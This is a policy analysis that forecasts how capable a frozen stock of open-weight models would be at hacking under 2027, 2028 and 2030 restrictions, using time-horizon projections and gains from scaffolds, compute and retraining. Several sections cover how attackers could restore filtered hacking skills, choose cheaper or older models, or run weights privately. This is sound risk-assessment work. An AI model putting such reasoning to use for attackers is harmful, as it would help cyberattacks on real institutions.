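The three dates are scenarios, but events in 2026 make them reasonable to plan for. On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passed any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the Chinese models that passed them as of 20 October.

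| Threshold | Chinese models that pass |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None (the largest used about 2 × 10^25) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's top ten on some measure | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The size threshold would miss V4.1 Flash, the main model in the attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The top-ten threshold might catch it, because usage is one of its measures. Developers could also avoid the size threshold by building models with just under 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba plans larger models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

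The draft restricts open release less than the thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public and proposes automatic licences for open-source technology. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such exports could go ahead once the company had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam quotes an analyst who finds it unclear how this would work in practice.

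Public comments closed on 15 November without an immediate decision. Two days later, the law firm JT&N wrote in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the list was still a draft and that companies could not yet rely on the easier treatment of open source. The scope of the controls was still unsettled on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies did take effect on the day of the announcement. China therefore hasn't stopped open releases. But if the draft becomes law, the government could restrict them quickly by ending automatic approval.

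Some developers already limit what they release. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro and Hy4, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The withheld model is probably Qwen4 Max. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Qwen4 Max as the highest-ranked Chinese model for building web pages in late November on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. It was 69 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, which means voters would prefer its answer about 60% of the time.

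Alibaba's decision may have little to do with safety. The company had already kept its best model closed by April 2026, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

The American proposals would do less to limit the stock. In July the White House reportedly favoured banning specific Chinese open models rather than all of them (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). Some officials reportedly wanted to put the developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models (Hindustan Times, *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*). These measures could reduce legal use in the United States, but the weights would remain available everywhere else. The government has also acted quickly against closed models. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic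 to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A freeze by January 2027 would happen only if China finished its rules within weeks and applied them much more strictly than the draft suggests, or if nearly all the leading open developers started withholding their weights. Both seem unlikely. January 2028 leaves another year for either to happen, perhaps after a serious attack. None of these measures limits training, so stopping the development of stronger models would probably require the United States and China to reach an agreement and find a way to verify compliance. January 2030 allows time for that.

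A restriction announced in advance could also make the stock stronger. As ChinaTalk notes, the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. If horizons double every 5.5 months, releasing a model three months earlier than planned makes the stock's horizon almost 50% longer on the day the restriction begins.

### If the lag holds

A projection needs a starting horizon for open models. METR skips some releases because it has limited capacity, and no public METR figure seems to exist for K3.1 Pro, V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3. Mozilla's fit offers an indirect estimate. It uses data up to 1 September 2026 and puts the best closed models at 8 to 12 hours, or about 10. Closed horizons doubled every 5.5 months in the same fit. With a lag of 4.4 months, open models at the start of June had the horizon that closed models had 7.4 months before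 September:

10 hours × 2^(−7.4/5.5) ≈ 4 hours

Using Mozilla's whole range gives about 3 to 5 hours. This may be too low, because METR already had trouble measuring Mythos Preview in May, which suggests that the very best closed models were above 10 hours. From that starting point, the projected horizon is

4 hours × 2^(months since June 2026 ÷ doubling time in months)

January 2028 is 19 months after June 2026. Doubling every 7 months, about the average since 2019, multiplies the horizon by 2^(19/7), or about 6.6. Doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 2^(19/4), or about 27. The table also includes Mozilla's rate for closed models. The longer times in brackets assume a 40-hour week.

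| Restriction begins | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 8 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| January 2028 | 26 hours | 44 hours | 108 hours (nearly 3 weeks) |
| January 2030 | 280 hours (7 weeks) | 900 hours (5 months) | 6,900 hours (over 3 years) |

The table shows 50% time horizons on tasks like METR's, with the scaffolds and budgets that testers use at release. All the figures for 2028 and 2030 exceed 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's older suite can measure reliably. The middle column is a sensible central estimate for 2027 and 2028. For 2030, the fastest rate gives a horizon about 25 times as long as the slowest, so the table gives only a rough idea of what a restriction starting that year might leave in circulation.

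The lag affects the estimates much less than the growth rate does. If the lag were 12 months instead of 4.4, the central estimate for January 2030 would fall from 900 hours to about 350, which is still far above the January 2028 estimate with the 4.4-month lag.

Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models' horizons. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and overtake closed ones in the summer of 2027. I doubt this will happen. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, and a developer that learns partly from closed models' outputs has less to copy as it catches up. Open models can improve faster for a while, but if the lag settles at a fixed number of months, both must improve at the same rate.

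If a restriction began in January 2027, the stock would consist mostly of models that already exist, perhaps with V4.1-Pro added. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the best models in a January 2028 stock would match closed models from June to September 2027, and the best in a January 2030 stock would match closed models from the middle of 2029. All three stocks would include Kimi K3, and the later two should include models that can reliably complete AISI's simulated attack.

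### If open releases stop gaining dangerous skills now

Developers might instead keep publishing models but remove or withhold dangerous abilities. The dangerous part of the stock would then stay at about its December 2026 level, 7 to 11 hours by the same formula, whether the restriction began in 2027, 2028 or 2030. Delaying a restriction would add useful open models without adding much danger.

Current filtering isn't strong enough to produce this result. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Filtering therefore cut the odds of success by a factor of about 2.2. On METR's curve with a steepness β of 1, that would shorten the horizon by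 the same factor, roughly what models gain in half a year. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has verified these results independently.

If filtering reduced later models' ability by the same factor, it would delay progress in hacking but not stop it. The central estimate for January 2028 would fall from 44 hours to about 20. To stop progress, developers would need stronger filters for each new generation, because they are still trying to improve their models at coding and long tasks, which hacking depends on. OpenAI's attempt to turn gpt-oss into a better hacker failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, which developers are working to fix.

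Tencent filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and testing systems by attacking them out of its model's training data, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Someone with the weights could try to restore this knowledge through fine-tuning or retrieval. Teaching a model a whole skill is probably harder than removing a refusal, but much of the missing material is public.

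All leading developers would also have to filter their models, because one unfiltered model can raise the ability of the whole stock. Z.ai prepared for the release of GLM-5.3 differently, by carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. The filtering that Moonshot and Tencent have described covers hacking, not biology, so it gives little reason to expect biological knowledge in open models to stop growing.

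Withholding the weights is more effective than filtering, because people can't retrain a model without its weights. But other companies would have to follow Alibaba, and a developer that withholds one model for business reasons may publish the next for the same reasons. The most likely course before a restriction falls between the two branches, with open models still getting better at hacking, but a few months later than they otherwise would.

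### The most dangerous copy need not be the newest

An attacker can choose any model in the stock, so adding a safer one doesn't reduce what attackers can do. Even if every model released after November 2026 had no hacking ability, attackers could still use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Newer models aren't always better than older ones at everything, even without filtering. In Arena's general rankings in late November, Kimi K3 scored 1488 and the newer K3.1 Pro scored 1483, a difference within the margin of error. Filtering makes it more likely that an older model is better at hacking. An attacker might reasonably prefer K3 or GLM-5.3 to Hy4, which came out months later but had far less attack material in its training. The best model for biological advice might be a different one, so governments would have to test the stock separately for each kind of harm.

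A weaker model can also be cheaper per success. ITHome lists K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 13 to 17 times the price of V4.1 Flash. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, K3.1 Pro would have to succeed at least 13 times as often to be cheaper per success. It could do so on a difficult break-in that V4.1 Flash almost never completes, but not on a task that V4.1 Flash completes 10% of the time, because it would need a success rate above 100%.

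The gap is wider for someone running the models privately. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of V4.1 Flash would take about 276 gigabytes, which would fit on four H100s with a little room to spare. K3 needs more than five times as much memory. A criminal who wants to avoid hosting companies may be unable to use the most capable model in the stock for years, until the hardware to run it becomes affordable.

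People also keep modifying old weights. A copy of K3 retrained for a particular kind of attack could be more dangerous than a newer model straight from its developer, just as add-ons made Stable Diffusion 1.5 more useful to abusers than its successor. Such copies may never appear on a public website. A government that listed the official releases on the day of the freeze would miss the modified versions people had already made.

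## How much could that stock do in the years after the freeze?

The projected horizons of 10 hours for January 2027, 44 hours for January 2028 and 900 hours for January 2030 are for each stock on the day of the freeze. The forecast below estimates how much improvements made after the freeze could extend those horizons in two and five years. It is an original calculation, not a published result, and several of its inputs are judgments based on a handful of experiments.

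The forecast covers the 50% time horizon on software and hacking tasks like METR's, for an attacker with a fixed budget. It assumes new tasks each year that use current software, so an old model's outdated knowledge can lower its time horizon. It leaves out anything defenders do.

### The inputs

Each input multiplies the horizon by some factor. Much of the evidence is about changes in the odds of success. If METR's curve has a steepness β of 1, the horizon changes by the same factor as the odds.

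| Source of change | After two years (low / central / high) | After five years (low / central / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolds | 1 / 1.3 / 1.6 | 1 / 1.5 / 2 |
| Cheaper inference compute | 1 / 1.2 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 1.7 / 7.6 |
| New tools | 1 / 1.1 / 1.4 | 1 / 1.2 / 1.8 |
| Small-scale retraining | 1 / 1.2 / 1.5 | 1 / 1.25 / 1.5 |
| Outdated knowledge | 0.8 / 0.9 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.8 / 0.9 |

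The scaffold values come from the earlier comparisons, in which one competent general scaffold had 1.3 to 2 times the odds of success of another. The low value is 1 because the best scaffold on the day of the freeze may already be close to the limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a capable coding agent helped little and often made performance worse.

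For compute, the low, central and high cases assume that running costs fall by a factor of 1.1, 1.4 and 2 a year, respectively. The high case also assumes that each doubling of the token budget lengthens the horizon by 50%, as in AISI's hacking tests. The central case assumes 25% and the low case 10%, because larger token budgets did little on several other kinds of task.

In a forum post, louismegatron is more optimistic about compute and calculates that Chinese open models could match leading closed models in METR's older data by making two attempts at each task, and still cost less. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which METR's results for GPT-5 contradict.

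Extra spending also can't make up for a model's lack of skill. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six closed models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training 33 times faster. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved on the volunteers' result by about 1% and 1.5%.

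The high value for tools is how much GLM-5.1 would improve on MCP-Atlas if it never made a bad tool call. The retraining values are the earlier estimate for general work. The knowledge values are based on the assumption that a model with good retrieval keeps 80% to 95% of its success rate after five years, with about half of the loss in the first two years.

### Why the gains overlap

Multiplying the four central gains after five years gives 1.5 × 1.7 × 1.2 × 1.25, or about 3.8. This is probably too high, because two improvements can fix the same failure. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 tasks, and a better scaffold and retraining would each fix 20 of them. With both, it solves 90 tasks if the two sets don't overlap, but only 70 if they are the same. In Qian and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests, the best harnesses together fixed 97% of the small model's errors, more than any one harness did,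 so even improvements of the same kind can partly add up.

Forecasts can also count the same gain twice. LATS, a 2023 scaffold that searches through many possible actions, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. A forecast double-counts this gain if it includes LATS as a better scaffold and then includes the extra tokens as a benefit of cheaper compute.

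*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* suggests that retraining can replace scaffolding too, because training a model as a coding agent teaches it much of what a scaffold would otherwise supply. Retraining on its own can also stop producing gains. In *ImProver 2* (2026), models trained on their own rewrites of mathematical proofs made most of their improvement early, levelled off after two or three rounds, and then got slightly worse.

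How much the gains overlap depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned technical data improved its results on science and engineering tests as much as about 5 times the training compute would have. Also taking the most common of many answers raised this to just over 6 times. On mathematics, adding that step raised the gain from over 67 times to over 2,000 times. Most of these figures are lower bounds, but the overlap was evidently large on science and engineering and small on mathematics.

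Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, proposed a simple rule for combining gains. They sort the gains from largest to smallest and count each one less than the one before:

combined gain = *G*₁ × *G*₂^*M* × *G*₃^(*M*²) × *G*₄^(*M*³)

If *M* is 1, the gains multiply in full. If *M* is 0, only the largest counts. They chose 0.6, partly by judgment and partly by checking a few combinations. With the central values for five years, the rule gives

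1.7 × 1.5^0.6 × 1.25^0.36 × 1.2^0.216 ≈ 2.4

The loss from outdated knowledge reduces this to about 2.0. The same method gives the other totals:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| After five years | 0.7 | 2.0 | 14 |

Lifland and colleagues consider values of *M* from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. Over that range, the central total for five years runs from 1.6 to 2.4, so the choice of *M* affects the total much less than the inputs do. The high total requires every input to favor the attacker, and more than half of the gain comes from running costs halving every year for five years.

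### SaferAI's much higher forecast

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues wrote a forecast for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, of how much more capable an open or leaked model becomes as people develop new ways to use it. They dated techniques from published papers, estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain on an average task, and combined the gains over time. Their line of best fit rises by a factor of 10 a year, which means a fixed model would improve each year as if its developer had used ten times as much training compute.

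A conversion from training compute to time horizon makes the two forecasts comparable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated one from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share a training method. They found that

horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.454

Ten times the compute therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Five years at SaferAI's rate would make it about 190 times longer, compared with 2 times in this report's central case and 14 times in its high case.

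I think the SaferAI rate is much too high for a model released in 2027. The rate is based on techniques that came out between 2020 and 2023, which researchers tested on different models rather than on a single one. Developers now build many of them into a model before release. Lifland and colleagues also allowed techniques that needed up to 10% of the original training compute or 100 times as much inference compute, and spending on such techniques was rising.

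They warn against taking the rate too seriously, and they expect diminishing returns on any one model. For example, they doubt that any later technique could make GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, later techniques would improve GPT-2 by less than 10,000 times the training compute would. Whitfill and colleagues' conversion implies that 10,000 times the compute would lengthen the horizon only about 65-fold. The figure could be lower, because horizons in their data levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

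The SaferAI forecast is still a reason to worry about surprises. Its trend comes from a period when people were discovering how to use language models, and another period like that could follow a freeze.

### Ceilings for the three dates

Multiplying each starting horizon by these totals gives the ceilings below. At the freeze, the range reflects uncertainty about how fast open models improve before then. In later years, it reflects only the low and high gains, applied to the central horizon. An asterisk marks extrapolations beyond 16 hours, the limit of METR's 1.1 suite.

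| Freeze | Year of estimate | Central ceiling | Range | Closed models it would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2027 | 10 hours | 8 to 13 hours | between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 |
| | 2029 | 14 hours | 8 to 36* hours | Opus 4.6 |
| | 2032 | 20* hours | 7 to 140* hours | roughly Mythos Preview |
| January 2028 | 2028 | 44* hours | 26* to 108* hours | models of August 2027 |
| | 2030 | 62* hours | 35* to 160* hours | models of November 2027 |
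| | 2033 | 88* hours | 31* to 620* hours | models of February 2028 |
| January 2030 | 2030 | 900* hours | 280* to 6,900* hours | models of August 2029 |
| | 2032 | 1,300* hours | 720* to 3,200* hours | models of November 2029 |
| | 2035 | 1,800* hours | 630* to 13,000* hours | models of February 2030 |

The named models come from METR's measurements. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the match is approximate. No closed model has yet reached the horizons listed for the later freezes, so the table gives the month in which closed models would reach them if the lag stays at 4.4 months and horizons double every 5.5 months. A rule that stopped all training would prevent some of those models from being built.

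Other evidence suggests a stronger stock in January 2027. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot published those results itself, though, and K3 did much worse in the government tests. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can already complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, the central starting horizons are probably too low as well.

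The number of hours also depends heavily on the kind of work. For software tasks that are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models in March 2026 between a month and several years. That estimate assumed a good scaffold and spending about as much as a person would cost. Naam's horizons for real work inside AI companies are much shorter. For a particular crime, the hours in the table could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, but the estimate of growth after a freeze should be a little more reliable.

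For narrow jobs with a clear test of success, central values of 3 for scaffolds and 2.5 for retraining would give a fivefold gain after five years. The forecast doesn't apply to biological advice, because a time horizon is a poor measure of it.

### How many months of progress is a gain worth?

Dividing progress into doublings makes it possible to compare improvement after a freeze with a delay in starting one. A gain of *G* is worth

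months of progress = log₂(*G*) × doubling time in months

If horizons double every 4 months, a fourfold gain, or two doublings, equals 8 months of progress. At that rate, a 12-month delay allows three doublings, which makes the starting horizon 8 times longer.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central gain after two years (1.4) | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months |
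| Central gain after five years (2.0) | 4 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| Fourfold gain | 8 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| High gain after five years (14) | 15 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| Effect of a year's delay on the starting horizon | 8 times longer | 4.5 times longer | 3.3 times longer |

In the central case, delaying the restriction by a year adds more to the stock than five years of improvement do, at any of these doubling times. In the high case, the delay adds less. A two-year delay, from January 2028 to January 2030, would add more than even the high-case improvement if horizons doubled every 4 or 5.5 months. If they doubled every 7 months, the two-year delay would make the starting horizon about 11 times longer, which is slightly less than the high-case gain.

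Later improvement therefore matters more if the delay is only a few months, if progress before the freeze is slow, or if the restriction lasts long enough for small yearly gains to add up. At the central rate, the ceiling rises about 15% a year, so it would take roughly 15 years to rise as much as it would during a one-year delay with a 4-month doubling time.

#### Could the doubling time change before 2030?

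Time horizons may not keep growing at their recent pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth once developers use a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning and can no longer scale it up so quickly.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power that developers use for research. Using OpenAI's projections for its spending, they expect closed models to reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. A month is about 170 working hours, so if they are right, even the low starting value of 280 hours for a January 2030 freeze is too high.

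Their model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research. METR's recent study of Anthropic gives a reason to doubt this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. If the whole frontier sped up by the same factor, cutting its doubling time from 5.5 months to about 2.9, a year's delay would make the stock's starting horizon about 18 times longer.

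Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

### If chips stop getting cheaper

Suppose governments control the production and rental of AI chips well enough that running costs stop falling on the day of the freeze. The compute factor then becomes 1 in every case:

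| Gain after five years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs keep falling | 0.7 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Running costs stop falling | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Chip controls would therefore make little difference in the central case but would remove most of the danger in the high case, so they are most useful as insurance against a long period of cheap computing. If worn-out chips became hard to replace, costs could rise and the ceiling could fall, though better serving software would partly offset this.

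Current rules are far from holding running costs steady. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that on 16 November the American government announced licence requirements for chips in any data centre that gives companies from China, Russia and certain other countries access to more computing than about 750 H100s provide. At four chips per copy, 750 H100s could run more than 180 copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the rule limits large companies but hardly affects a criminal who rents one server. To hold running costs steady, a government would have to limit the total supply of chips, which would heavily burden honest users.

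### If automated scaffold search works better than expected

The central case gives scaffolds a factor of 1.5 over five years. If automated search instead raised the odds of success on general work fivefold, the total factor for five years would be about 6 instead of 2. A fivefold gain lies between the average and best harness gains for GPT-5.4-mini, although those started from no harness at all. The delay added by later improvement would still be under a year, at about 10 months, if horizons double every 4 months. It would be more than a year if they double every 5.5 months, and about 18 months if they double every 7.

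Chip controls would do little about this kind of progress. Without any fall in running costs, the gain would still be about 5.

Fast automated improvement may depend on which models are available to do the searching. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents could turn raw pretrained models into useful ones, which is harder than writing a scaffold. Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions. Two open-weight models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, produced no improvement, scoring 7.5% and 7.2%. If governments withdrew closed models, open models of that quality could do little to improve themselves. Open models in 2028 or 2030 should be far more capable, so a later freeze would raise the starting point and also make fast automated improvement more likely.

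### What would change the forecast?

The most useful evidence would come from testing one open model repeatedly over several years, and Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated company attack is a good candidate. The simulated network doesn't change, so the model's outdated knowledge shouldn't matter. If K3's true success rate is 10%, as its first ten runs suggest, the central gains would raise it to about 20% after five years and the high gains to about 60%. A rate of 50% by 2029 would show that the central forecast was far too low. AISI would need many more than ten runs each time to tell the central forecast from the high one.

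*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a way to separate the causes. A tester keeps the model fixed and runs it first with no tools, then adds the ability to run tests, then search, and finally the ability to write and keep new tools. The paper predicts that performance will level off at each of the first three stages and that new tools will raise the plateau. Only an agent that builds its own tools could raise its plateau within a run. If old open models could do this on hacking tasks, the forecast should go up, because the agents would keep becoming more capable without waiting for people to write new software.

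Several other observations would raise the forecast:

- GLM-5.2 gets well past step 11 of AISI's attack with nothing new except a scaffold.
- The cost of running an unchanged model falls by half or more for several years in a row.
- A fine-tune that costs a few hundred dollars doubles the odds of success on unfamiliar hacking tasks.

The forecast should come down if old models keep failing the same tasks even with ten times as many tokens, if chip rents rise faster than serving software improves, or if retrieval stops helping once a model is three or four years out of date. No capable open agent is old enough yet to test the last condition.
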